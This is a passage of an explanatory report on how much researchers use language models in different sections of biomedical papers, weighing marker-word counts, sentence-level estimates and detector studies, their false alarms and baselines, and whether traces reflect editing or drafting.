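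Most papers with a trace in the Methods also have one in the Discussion. Traces appear in the Methods of 54% of papers and in the Discussion of 78%, but only 89% of papers have a trace anywhere. At least 43% of papers must therefore have traces in both sections, which is about four in five of those with a trace in the Methods. A smaller share of the papers with a trace in the Discussion also have one in the Methods. Between 24% and 35% of all papers have a trace in the Discussion and none in the Methods, and the gap between the two sections comes mainly from these papers. Their authors seem to have used a model for the Discussion and either left the Methods alone or changed them too little to leave a trace.

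## Do other studies find the same difference between sections?

Other studies mostly find the same difference. Two large studies, one of biomedical papers and one of computer science papers, found fewer machine-written sentences in Methods than in Introductions and closing sections. Staff at the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) screened submitted manuscripts with a detector, a program that judges whether an individual text was machine-written, and it flagged abstracts more than twice as often as Methods sections. A small study of neurosurgery papers found slightly more signs of machine writing in Methods than in the Discussion, but the difference comes from two short pieces of text. Because these studies count different things, they can support the ranking of the sections but not the figures of 68% and 32%.

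### Estimates of machine-written sentences

The closest comparison uses the same archive as the August preprint. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, analyzed 2,059,622 full papers from PMC's Open Access Subset that journals accepted between 2021 and 2024. The two samples almost certainly overlap, but Holzwarth and colleagues had only 1,194,287 papers, so at least 865,000 papers in the larger study were not in theirs.

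Liu and colleagues used a method from Liang and colleagues instead of marker words. It compares the words of each sentence with two reference collections, one of sentences by humans and one of sentences by a language model. To build the second collection, Liang's team took paragraphs written before ChatGPT, had a model reduce each one to an outline, and then had it expand the outline into a paragraph. This imitates an author who gives a model notes and asks for prose.

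For each word, the method records the share of sentences that contain it in each collection. Suppose "underscores" appears in one human sentence in 1,000 and in one model sentence in 50. The word then makes a sentence 20 times as probable under the model's frequencies as under the human ones. Every other word shifts the balance a little, including the words that the sentence lacks. Multiplying all these probabilities gives P(x), the probability of sentence x under the human frequencies, and Q(x), its probability under the model's. The estimated share of machine-written sentences, α, is the value between 0 and 1 that makes this sum over a paper's sentences as large as possible:

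Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

The expression in brackets is a mixture like the one in the marker-word calculation, but of sentences instead of whole texts. Unlike that calculation, it relies on word frequencies measured in model output. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on text with a known share of machine-written sentences, between 0% and 25%, the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

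In the PMC papers, the share of machine-written sentences rose much more in the Introduction and Discussion than in the Methods and Results. Liu and colleagues show this comparison as a graph and give percentages for the Introduction and Discussion combined. The combined share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from countries where few people speak English, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. The starting values predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly false alarms, so the rises of 15.5 and 11.4 points reflect language model use better than the final levels do.

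The team also repeated its comparison of different groups of authors using only the Methods and Results. The rises were much smaller, but the pattern was broadly the same, with larger rises in papers from non-English-speaking countries and lower-ranked institutions. Noise alone would be unlikely to reproduce that pattern, so the method seems to detect some real language model use in these sections, though less than in the Introduction and Discussion.

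This agrees with the preprint's equal-length figures for 2024, which divide the four sections in the same way. Since the samples overlap, the agreement is mainly evidence that the gap does not depend on one list of 379 marker words, and weaker evidence that the gap exists outside open-access biomedicine. The word frequencies also come from a narrow source, Liang's work on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, where it covered only abstracts.

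In computer science preprints up to September 2024, Liang and colleagues found a higher share of machine-written sentences in abstracts, introductions, related work and conclusions than in methods and experiments. The related work section briefly surveys earlier research, and the experiments section roughly corresponds to the Results in a biomedical paper. The team found a similar difference in electrical engineering and systems science.

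The order is the same as in biomedicine, although the papers have different sections and largely different authors. The abstract and the introduction are also close together in most of the fields that the study covers:

| Papers, September 2024 | Machine-written sentences in abstracts | In introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% | 18.4% |
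| Fifteen *Nature* portfolio journals | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.1% |

Only mathematics shows a large relative difference. In the biomedical preprint, too, the equal-length figures for Abstracts and Introductions were close in 2024.

The method is known to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a doctoral dissertation by the study's first author, reports tests on peer reviews of conference papers. In one test, the method estimated a true share of 0% as 1.6% and a true share of 25% as 22.7%, so a real gap of 25 points would appear as about 21. This error makes sections look more alike than they are, so it can't explain the gap between them.

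A different error could widen the gap. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used a version of the method that counts only adjectives. They ran it on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when hardly any can have had help from ChatGPT. It classed 13.1% of the review papers as machine-written, but only 1.9% of the others. Literature reviews evidently resemble a model's prose more than most research writing does. A related-work section is a small literature review, so its figure may be too high for the same reason.

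The PMC study is less exposed to this problem because it compares sections by their rise since ChatGPT. If an Introduction always looked slightly machine-written, that would raise both the starting point and the end point. Liang and colleagues used all words instead of adjectives alone, and their estimate for computer science in November 2022 was 2.4%. False alarms at that rate would have little effect on a share of around 20%, though the rate may differ between sections.

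### Why shares of sentences and shares of papers do not compare

Holzwarth and colleagues found traces in 43% of Discussion sections published in 2024, more than twice the share of machine-written sentences that Liu and colleagues found in Introductions and Discussions. Both can be right. If all sections are equally long, the two kinds of share are related as follows:

share of sentences = share of sections with help × average portion of each assisted section that a model wrote

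A sentence share of 19% could mean that a model wrote 44% of the sentences in 43% of the sections, or every sentence in 19% of the sections and none in the rest. Dividing one published figure by the other does not give the typical portion a model wrote in sections with traces, because the two methods count different kinds of help. Light proofreading barely changes the sentence estimate, but a few new marker words can be enough to leave a trace in a section.

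Detector studies produce a third kind of count, which depends on how much machine-written text researchers require before they count a paper. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covers articles in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025. It counted an article if a commercial detector, Originality.AI, gave a probability of at least one half that more than 10% of the text was machine-written. If the leg-cramp team used a model to reword one paragraph of a long paper, the paper would probably not be counted, though it could well contain a trace.

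The choice of count can change the apparent gap between sections completely. Imagine 100 papers with sections of equal length. A model has written half of the sentences in 80 of the Discussions, and a fifth of the sentences in 50 of the Methods sections. Three studies of these papers, all free of error, could report the following:

| What the study counts | Discussion | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with any machine-written text | 80% | 50% |
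| Machine-written sentences | 40% | 10% |
| Sections that are more than 30% machine-written | 80% | 0% |

The Discussion has the highest percentage in every row, but its lead is a factor of 1.6 in the first row, a factor of four in the second, and unbounded in the third. The percentages and ratios don't generalize from one study to another. The order of the sections is more reliable, but it could also change if many papers used a little help in one section and few papers used a lot in another.

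The different dates also make the results hard to compare. The sentence studies end in 2024, when the equal-length figure for the Discussion was about half its December 2025 level. Even with identical methods, their results would be far below the preprint's latest figures.

### What a detector finds in abstracts and Methods

Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, screened manuscripts submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. They ran 46,500 abstracts and 46,021 Methods sections through a detector, which was Pangram according to infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025).

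The researchers chose the Abstract and Methods partly because the submission system already stored both as plain text. They also expected authors to use language models most in the Abstract, and had noticed that Methods sections can produce false alarms. The study doesn't cover the Discussion, so it tests only one part of the preprint's pattern, the gap between Abstract and Methods.

In 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts (2,749 of 11,959) and 10% of Methods sections (1,209 of 11,875). With so many texts, chance can't explain a difference of 13 points. Differences between authors or journals can't explain it either, because almost every manuscript supplied both an abstract and a Methods section. The share of abstracts flagged ranged from about 12% to 33% across journals.

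False alarms explain almost none of the difference either. Evanko and Di Natale checked the detector on manuscripts from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) and 13 of 18,303 Methods sections (0.07%). At those rates, about 26 of the abstracts and eight of the Methods sections flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. This is the most direct check in any of the section comparisons because it uses the same journals, sections and detector.

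The ratio between abstracts and Methods was about 2.3, which happens to match the preprint's equal-length figures for 2024 (32% and 14%). This seems odd at first because the AACR team screened entire Methods sections, and the preprint's whole-section figures for that year are nearly equal (31% for Abstracts and 29% for Methods).

This is probably because Evanko and Di Natale classified each text by its average score. One machine-written paragraph makes up most of an abstract but only a small part of a Methods section, where the human-written paragraphs would pull the average down. The marker-word method can count the whole section because of that one paragraph. So the AACR figures support a gap between the two sections, but the close match between the ratios is at least partly luck.

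The manuscripts were submissions, and many never appeared in these journals. Those with machine-written text were substantially more likely to be rejected before peer review, so the shares among published papers may be lower. The gap between sections could also be larger or smaller.

Elazar and Antoniak used Pangram to compare abstracts with full texts. They screened the titles and abstracts of 100 computer science papers from each month of 2023 to 2025, and Pangram flagged 437. They could extract the full text of 430 of these papers, and Pangram flagged only 249 (57.9%) of the full texts.

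This fits a pattern in which authors get more help with the abstract than with the rest. Pangram classified each full text as a whole, so its results don't show which other sections the authors wrote themselves. In biomedical papers with typical section lengths, Methods and Results make up nearly two-thirds of the main text, so a paper with a machine-written Introduction and Discussion could still look mostly human. The same could happen with computer science papers, although they divide their space differently.

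Elazar and Antoniak also checked the full text only where the abstract had already been flagged, so the flagged share could fall but not rise. They would have missed any paper with a human abstract and a machine-written body. They also counted abstracts that Pangram labelled "Possibly AI", and some of these borderline cases might have received a different label on any second piece of text by the same authors. The detector flagged none of the papers they tested from 2020 to 2022, so outright false alarms are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

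The researchers also compared reviews with other papers. Among papers with a flagged abstract, Pangram flagged the full text of 33 of 65 reviews (50.8%) and 216 of 365 other papers (59.2%). They suggest that people writing reviews more often use a language model for the abstract alone. If so, that would be some evidence against the idea that people use language models more for interpretive prose, because reviews contain a great deal of it. But with only 65 reviews, the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. Across the whole sample in 2025, Pangram flagged the full text of 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers.

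### The neurosurgery study that disagrees

Schneider, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Text in Neurosurgical Publications*, examined 100 papers published in 2023 and 2024 in five neurosurgery and spine journals. They cut the papers into pieces of about 200 words and ran a detector on each. This is a good way to compare sections because it handles differences in length much as the preprint's 255-word passages do. It also covers every section, unlike the AACR study.

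| Section | Pieces | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 171 | 14 | 8.2% |
| Methods | 429 | 9 | 2.1% |
| Discussion | 553 | 9 | 1.6% |
| Conclusion | 218 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Results | 860 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Introduction | 221 | 1 | 0.5% |

The high figure for abstracts agrees with the other studies, but the rest of the order, with Methods second and the Introduction last, does not. Schneider and colleagues write that abstracts and Methods were "disproportionately identified", and suggest that language models are particularly useful for structured prose. If this were confirmed, it would seriously weaken the view that researchers use language models mainly for interpretation.

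The counts are far too small to establish a difference between sections. Methods and Discussion each had nine flagged pieces, and with seven instead of nine the Methods share would also have been 1.6%. The team found a significant association between section and flagging with abstracts included, but not without them. Even that test probably overstated how informative the data were, because the 41 flagged pieces came from only 20 papers, and pieces by the same authors are not independent evidence.

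The detector is a more serious difficulty, because it may not have found any machine-written text. It flagged a piece only if a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labelled it machine-written and its perplexity was below 100. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts each next word of a text. A value of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 100 equally likely words. Machine-written text tends to score low because a model usually picks words that language models give a high probability.

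Schneider and colleagues put the false-alarm rate of the combined test at 1%. In 2,452 pieces, that would produce about 25 false alarms, more than half of the 41 flagged. The 1% is the product of a published 10% rate for the classifier and another 10% for perplexity. But the team set its perplexity limit at the lowest quarter of its own data, so about 25% of the pieces would meet that condition whoever wrote them. Replacing the 10% for perplexity with 25% gives an expected 61 false alarms, more than the number of pieces flagged.

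Both calculations assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both wrongly flag predictable prose, false alarms will be even more common. The actual false-alarm rates for neurosurgery papers are unknown. The team could have estimated them directly by running its detector on papers from before ChatGPT, but did not. It deliberately chose older methods to show how poorly they might detect text from current language models. The accuracy figures for these methods come from tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT, so the detector may also have missed much of the machine-written text.

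### False alarms on predictable prose

A test that relies on low perplexity will also flag predictable human writing. Of the 20 papers with flagged pieces, 12 were systematic reviews and six were meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The Methods sections of such papers follow strict conventions. Almost any reader in the field could complete "Two reviewers independently screened the titles and" with "abstracts". Hundreds of teams have written that sentence before, so it has low perplexity even when no language model was involved.

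Structured abstracts in medical journals are somewhat similar, with fixed headings and stock phrases for the aim and conclusion. Schneider and colleagues said this was a likely source of false positives, so they repeated their analysis without abstracts.

Experiments on student essays support the explanation. In a test described by Liang, seven detectors wrongly classed more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English examination as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven got wrong had lower perplexity than the others. False alarms fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, and rose when they had it simplify the American essays. The detectors' results therefore depended partly on how predictable the wording was, and not just on some other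 difference between the two groups of students.

Older detectors can also fail for reasons unrelated to predictability. In another of Liang's tests, on sentences from peer reviews, a detector built on RoBERTa classed over 99% as machine-written, whether the true share was 0% or 25%. A second detector classed fewer than 1% as machine-written throughout. Schneider and colleagues used a different classifier, but a detector that scores well on general text may still fail on academic prose.

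The AACR results show that a newer detector can avoid most of these mistakes. On text written before ChatGPT, its false-alarm rate was lower for Methods sections than for abstracts, even though Evanko and Di Natale had expected trouble with Methods. False alarms on formulaic prose would also raise the figure for Methods, so they might explain why Methods came second in the neurosurgery study, but not why the larger studies found so little machine-written text there.

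## Could the low figure for Methods come from how it is measured?

The measurement probably explains part of the gap between Methods and Discussion, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A marker-word estimate depends on how often authors use a language model and on how often the model-assisted text contains a marker word. If authors used models equally in both sections, but the model-assisted text contained fewer marker words in Methods, the estimate for Methods would be too low. The published figures of 68% and 32% could reflect a large difference in use, or a smaller one that the choice of marker words exaggerates.

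### Where marker words fit

Holzwarth and colleagues took their 379 marker words from the earlier study of abstracts and also used abstracts to check whether the words had become more common. The list therefore contains words that models add to abstracts, but models may add different words when they rewrite a description of a procedure.

Procedural prose also has fewer places for such words. The leg-cramp team wrote in its Methods, "Participants stretched each calf against a wall for 30 seconds, three times, in the hour before bed." A model might change the ending to "within one hour of bedtime", which adds the marker word "within", but it could hardly add "crucial" or "insights" without changing what the sentence reports. In the Discussion, it could easily write "These results highlight the potential of stretching", which contains the marker words "these" and "potential".

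Liu and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Citing Nwogu's and Kanoksilapatham's linguistic studies of medical and biochemistry papers, they describe the Introduction and Discussion as the sections where authors position and interpret their work, and Methods and Results as more "procedurally and empirically constrained". They take the gap between these sections in their own data as a sign that researchers use models more for interpretive writing. But the gap could appear even if researchers used models equally in every section, because a model has less to change in constrained text.

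Some words that models favour do suit a Methods section. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) gives word frequencies for papers that a language model rewrote. "Utilize" became about seven times as frequent, "assess" nearly five times and "employ" three and a half times. If the leg-cramp team asked a model to polish "We used diaries to count cramps", it could well return "We employed diaries to assess cramp frequency". So a model's help with Methods can leave traces, but a word list compiled from abstracts may include too few such words to detect them.

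Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, compared abstracts with full texts. They searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI, dated 2021 to 2025, for 80 terms that earlier studies or chatbots had linked to language models. "Enhance" and its other forms increased relatively more in abstracts, while "robustly", "leveraged" and "showcase" increased more in full texts. Four terms, including "crucially" and "harnessed", became more common in full texts and less common in abstracts. They conclude that abstracts are a poor guide to full texts for any single term but a better one for many terms together.

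That conclusion is fairly reassuring for the biomedical estimates, which pool many words. The median term also rose slightly more in full texts (3.5-fold) than in abstracts (2.9-fold), so such words are still useful markers outside the abstract. However, Thelwall and Kousha counted an article if a term appeared anywhere in its main text. Their result would be the same if all the extra uses were in Introductions and Discussions, so it does not show that the words reveal language-model use in Methods.

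### How equal use could give unequal estimates

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose authors used a model for 60% of passages in both the Methods and the Discussion, and half of all unassisted passages contain a marker word. Suppose also that 95% of assisted passages in the Discussion contain one, but only 75% of those in the Methods.

| Out of 100 passages | Discussion | Methods |
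|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, without a marker word | 20 | 20 |
| Assisted, without a marker word | 3 | 15 |
| All passages without a marker word | 23 | 35 |
| Expected number if nobody used a model | 50 | 50 |
| Estimated share | 1 − 23/50 = 54% | 1 − 35/50 = 30% |

The true share is 60% in both sections, but the estimates are 54% and 30%. Their ratio of 1.8 is close to the published ratio of about two.

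The difference in visibility would have to be somewhat larger to explain the real figures. If the Discussion estimate of 68% is right and the true share for Methods is the same, the Methods estimate of 32% would reflect only 47% of the assisted Methods passages. Passages without any chosen word would then have to be 53% as common among assisted Methods passages as among unassisted ones. If 40 of every 100 unassisted passages lacked the words, 21 of every 100 assisted ones would have to lack them too. That seems too many if models typically rewrote every sentence, but it is plausible if they mostly corrected a few verb endings.

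Holzwarth and colleagues chose the marker words separately for each section, which deals with part of the problem. If marker words are simply rarer in Methods, the procedure can include more of the common ones until enough passages contain at least one. The invented example assumes this has worked, since the baseline frequency is 50% in both sections.

The remaining difference is how many chosen words the model adds. If the chosen words occur independently, a 50% share of passages with at least one of them corresponds to an average of 0.7 chosen words per passage, 75% to 1.4 and 95% to 3.0. The model in the example therefore doubles the number of chosen words in a Methods passage and more than quadruples it in a Discussion passage. Choosing a different set helps only if the model adds some other words on the list more strongly in Methods, and it can't bring in words that aren't on the list.

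### Evidence from longer texts and other methods

Whole sections give a model more room to leave a trace, so low visibility should affect them less. For December 2025, the whole-section estimates are 78% for the Discussion and 54% for the Methods. If the true share were 78% in both, assisted Methods sections would have to lack the chosen words 31% as often as unassisted ones. That is hard to believe for a typical 1,270-word Methods section if a model went over all of it, but easier to believe if the model worked on only a few sentences. However, a long text needs a more restricted set of marker words, which weakens this test.

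The study by Liu and colleagues does not rely on the 379 marker words, but its word frequencies for both human-written and machine-written sentences also come from abstracts, in this case from bioRxiv. Liang and colleagues, who compiled those frequencies, left out even the introductions because they could not download bioRxiv papers in bulk.

Neither reference collection is likely to contain many sentences like "We incubated the samples overnight at 37 °C", so the comparison has little to go on. If a model changes such sentences in ways that it seldom changes abstracts, the comparison will tend to miss its help. It could also overestimate that help if ordinary Methods wording resembles a model's abstracts, although comparing each section with its own level before ChatGPT removes much of this error. The same weakness could affect both PMC studies, so their agreement is weak evidence about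 how visible a model's help is in Methods.

The cancer association's screening of manuscripts, which also found a gap between abstracts and Methods, is more independent because its detector uses neither word list. The detector very rarely mistakes human-written Methods for machine-written ones, but such a detector might also miss more of the machine-written ones. Old manuscripts cannot show how much it misses, because they contain no machine-written text.

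Some direct evidence suggests that detectors work better on some sections than on others. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025) tests several detectors on paragraphs from Introductions, Methods, Results and Discussions. Performance varied "substantially across sections", which the study attributes to differences in rhetorical style, the density of technical terms and the function of the text. Two sections with the same share of machine-written text could therefore have different shares flagged.

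Still, if researchers used models equally in every section, the fact that such use is harder to detect in Methods would alone have to explain large gaps in marker words, sentence probabilities and the scores of a modern detector. That is possible, but biomedical researchers probably do use models less for Methods, by a margin smaller than the published factor of two.

In astronomy papers, Saad and Ting measured how often 38 marker words appeared per thousand words in each of five sections, including the methods and data section and the discussion. The rate rose by a similar factor in all five. In the invented example above, the average number of chosen words rises threefold in the Discussion but only 1.6-fold in the Methods. If authors used models half as often for Methods, with the same effect on the wording, the rise would also be smaller there. The astronomy result therefore fits neither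 explanation of the biomedical gap. The simplest reading is that astronomers use models about equally throughout their papers.

Astronomers may write differently from biomedical researchers, or the way of counting may matter. A rate per thousand words can double whether marker words are rare or common in a section, but a count of passages with at least one marker word depends on how common those words already were. Repeating the astronomers' count on PMC papers would help distinguish these explanations. If the rate rose by the same factor in biomedical Methods and Discussions, the published gap would look much more like a result of counting passages.

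### Why some groups count more than others

Pooled estimates also lean towards authors who seldom used marker words before ChatGPT, and a formula shows how far. Suppose each group of authors makes up a share w of the papers, has its own baseline frequency p, and uses a language model for a share β of its papers. Suppose also that every assisted paper contains a marker word. In each group, the share of papers without one is then (1 − β)(1 − p). Adding up the groups and dividing by the total expected without language models gives

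pooled estimate = Σ w(1 − p)β / Σ w(1 − p)

This is an average in which each group counts in proportion to the papers that would have lacked marker words anyway.

The country figures from Holzwarth and colleagues provide a way to test this. All percentages below are for full papers and are based on the fixed set of 251 marker words, with standard errors between 2 and 7 points.

| Country of first author | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated share assisted, 2025 |
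|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| India | 86% | 96% | 69% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| All with a native English-speaking majority | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All others | 79% | 95% | 72% |

If every paper counts equally, the average of the last two rows is 61%. The formula instead weights each paper by the share of its group that lacked a marker word in 2022, which was 8% for papers from native English-speaking countries and 21% for the others. The first group therefore has 15% of the weight, although it has 32% of the papers. The weighted average is 67%, close to the preprint's pooled estimate of 68%.

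This calculation from the published table is approximate, partly because it uses the 2022 frequencies, whereas the method projects a baseline for 2025. But working backwards from the 2025 columns to the projected baselines also gives 67%, so the match does not depend on using the 2022 frequencies.

The same effect would widen the gap between sections if the two groups differ more in their Discussions than in their formulaic Methods, because the Discussion estimate would lean further towards the heavier users. For full papers, the lean is about six percentage points. Even if all six points affected the Discussion and none affected the Methods, they would explain only a small part of the 36-point gap at equal length.

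The country figures raise the same doubt about visibility as the section figures. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may use language models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural style words. Richard She's *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026) makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference between countries. It surveyed 2025 papers from 13 biomedical journals, leaving out their Methods. The detector Pangram flagged at least one passage in 32% of papers from South Korean institutions, 26% from Chinese ones and 7.4% from American ones. Thorough rewriting by a native speaker could also hide text from a detector, but deleting a few conspicuous words probably would not.

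### Why a passage from the full paper gives only 40%

The weighting formula also helps with an oddity in the section estimates. A random passage from the four main sections combined has an estimated 40% chance of a trace. Such a passage comes from each section in proportion to its length, so its estimate should be close to the average of the section estimates, weighted by length. Using the median lengths and the December 2025 figures, that average is

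(595 × 59% + 1,270 × 32% + 1,852 × 46% + 1,179 × 68%) / 4,896 = 49%

The nine-point difference is almost three times the combined standard error, if the errors are independent. For the whole of 2025, the average is 40% and the published estimate is 36%, so the December difference was not due to chance. Both averages are calculated from the published tables, using median lengths in place of the actual mix of passages.

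Here the groups in the formula are sections instead of countries. If human-written Methods passages contain few marker words, they make up a large part of the passages that would lack one, so the pooled estimate gives them more weight. With invented baselines of 90% for the Introduction and Discussion, 70% for the Results and 50% for the Methods, the average falls from 49% to 42%, most of the way to the published figure.

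Using a single set of marker words for all four sections may account for the rest, if that set misses more assisted text in Methods than elsewhere. Either explanation requires marker words to fit less well in Methods, so the 40% indirectly supports the idea that procedural prose has fewer places for them. It doesn't show whether a model's help also adds fewer of them there, a difference that choosing a separate set for each section cannot correct.

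### What if human vocabulary has changed?

All these estimates compare the observed frequency with a projection of how people would be writing without language models. Holzwarth and colleagues call this their central assumption and acknowledge that it becomes weaker with each year since ChatGPT's release. People may pick up words that models overuse from reading so much model-written prose, and the preprint cites evidence that this is already happening in speech. They may also avoid those words so that readers don't suspect them of using a model.

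Copying could widen the gap between sections if people copied the words mainly into their Discussions. Suppose 50% of unaided Discussion passages are projected to contain a marker word, but 60% now do. If the true assisted share is also 60% and every assisted passage contains a marker word, 84% of all Discussion passages will contain one. The estimated assisted share will be (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 68%, which is eight points too high.

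In at least one neighbouring field, a straight line fits the years before ChatGPT well. According to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), the rate of marker words in engineering abstracts rose from 22.3 per 10,000 words in 2015 to 25.9 in 2022, with no year more than 2.5% off the trend. The trend projected 27.0 for 2025, but the rate was 55.4. Gradual changes in taste could hardly produce such a jump, although they could move an estimate by several points.

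In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026) objects that language was changing long before language models existed. The editor would like to see the same analysis comparing 2006–2010 with 2011–2015 as a control, which would be a good test of whether similar jumps happen without them. The engineering trend and the biomedical comparisons for 2013 to 2019 partly address the objection, but neither can show whether people's own writing began to change faster after 2022.

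The evidence that writers avoid known marker words is clearer. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, reports that Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta tracked marker words over time and found that the use of several dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of a language model. Other words, such as "significant", kept rising. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), Andrew Gray therefore concentrated on words that the publicity seemed not to have affected, including "crucial", "potential" and "these".

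Thelwall and Kousha found a similar split in MDPI articles. Thirty of their 80 terms became less common between 2024 and 2025. The share of articles containing "delve" fell from 4.9% to 2.1%, while the share containing "enhance" rose from 52.1% to 65.3%. Authors seem to have learned to delete words that are well known as signs of language model use, but not more ordinary words.

If the words best known as signs of a language model appear mainly in interpretive prose, writers who avoid them lower the Discussion estimate more than the Methods estimate, and the real gap is wider than the published one. Writers who copy these words into their own prose have the opposite effect. Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by a model.

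Saad and Ting show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They estimated the ordinary rate of marker words from papers published before 2020 and projected it forward in three ways. The first baseline continues the earlier upward trend in a straight line, the second stays at its 2020 level, so that any later rise counts as model use, and the third follows the drift in neutral words such as "galaxy" and "observed". For 2025, they estimated an assisted share of 54% with the straight line, about 80% with the constant baseline, and a figure in between with the third.

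A range of 26 points is nearly as large as the biomedical gap between Discussion and Methods. The gap is less sensitive to the baseline than the individual estimates, because an error that affects all sections alike moves all the estimates in the same direction. The gap would be distorted much only if human vocabulary changed more in one section than in another.

The astronomers also did not assume that every assisted text contains a marker word. They found 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model, and measured how often the marker words appeared in them. Marker words were 2.6 to 6.8 times as common as usual, depending on the quarter, while neutral words were only 1.05 to 1.2 times as common. Using these papers let the astronomers measure real assisted writing without guessing which prompts authors use.

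Authors who disclose using a language model may not be typical. Only 0.81% of the astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed any use. If authors who disclose it leave twice as many marker words as those who don't, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 points. If they leave half as many, it falls by four points. A disclosure also may not show which sections the model helped with, so comparing marker words in the Methods and Discussions of these papers would not by itself show whether models are used less in Methods or their use is just harder to detect there.

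### A test that could settle the question

The missing quantity is the share of assisted passages in each section that contain a chosen marker word. Researchers could measure it by having several language models edit Methods and Discussion passages published before 2022, all under the same instructions. They would then count how many edited passages contain a word from the set that Holzwarth and colleagues chose for that section. The instructions would have to range from correcting grammar to rewriting from notes, because the share surely depends on how much the model changes.

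Researchers could use the results to correct the published estimates. Suppose the test showed that the method detects 95% of assisted Discussion passages but only 60% of assisted Methods passages. Dividing by these shares would raise the December 2025 estimate from 68% to 72% for the Discussion and from 32% to 53% for the Methods, reducing the gap between the two sections by about half.

Nobody appears to have published this test, although several teams have come close. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes an experiment in which many versions of language models rewrote the abstracts of 4,000 articles, producing 91,953 usable rewrites. Four existing detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. The experiment has the right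 design and plenty of text, but it covers only abstracts.

Richard She removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten papers published in 2021 and had four models write the missing section from the rest of the paper. Pangram classified every section written by three of the models as fully machine-written. For the fourth, the newly released ChatGPT 5.1, it classified seven of ten abstracts, eight of ten introductions and nine of ten discussions that way. The experiment left out Methods, and it tested drafting whole sections instead of light editing. The span-level detection study included paragraphs from Methods, but it measured how well detectors perform, so it does not show how many marker words a model adds to each section.

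## Do the traces come from editing or from drafting?

Most of the traces probably come from editing, which often goes beyond correcting grammar. Some authors also have a model draft text for them, but nobody knows how many. Wholly machine-written papers appear to be rare in well-known biomedical journals. The evidence comes from methods that respond differently to light and heavy help, from surveys of researchers, and from what authors tell journals, because marker words can't be used to distinguish editing from drafting.

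### Why marker words cannot separate the two

Suppose the leg-cramp team writes "Stretching might be good for old people with cramps, and it costs nothing" and asks a model to polish it. The model returns "These results highlight the potential of stretching as a free treatment for older adults." Another team types "stretching works, free, older adults" and asks for a sentence, and the model returns the same sentence. The first team used the model for editing and the second for drafting, but both papers contain "these" and "potential".

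The mixture equation has the same limitation. Let e be the share of texts that a model edited and d the share that it drafted, and let p_edit and p_draft be the shares of those texts that contain a marker word. Then

q = (1 − e − d) × p_human + e × p_edit + d × p_draft

One equation cannot determine two unknown shares, even if researchers know all the frequencies. Holzwarth and colleagues pool marker words until nearly every assisted text contains at least one, so p_edit and p_draft are both close to 1. If a model edited 60% of texts and drafted 8%, q would be about the same as if it had edited 8% and drafted 60%. The method can estimate the 68% total well only because it ignores how much the model changed each text.

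A second set of words, much more common in drafted text than in edited text, would provide a second equation. Researchers would have to prompt language models to produce both kinds of text and measure how often each contains those words, and the results would depend on the models and prompts they chose. A model that rewrites a paragraph freely may also add as many marker words as one that drafts it from notes.

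The spread of traces within a section also does little to distinguish drafting from editing. Most passages in an assisted Discussion have a trace, which we would expect whether a model drafted the section or the authors wrote it themselves and asked a model to improve it.

### How much proofreading changes a text

The method for estimating the share of machine-written sentences is much less sensitive to light editing. Liang and colleagues had a language model proofread 1,000 abstracts from each of five fields, including computer science and physics. Proofreading raised the estimated share by only about one percentage point.

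Liu and colleagues, who applied the same method to PMC papers, also report that in Liang's tests the estimate was about 50% for text that a model had restructured and as high as 97% for text that it had generated in full.

In the Introductions and Discussions of PMC papers, the share of machine-written sentences rose by 15.5 points for countries where few people speak English and by 11.4 points for English-speaking countries. Given these results, proofreading with a model would explain only about one point of either rise, even if every author had done it.

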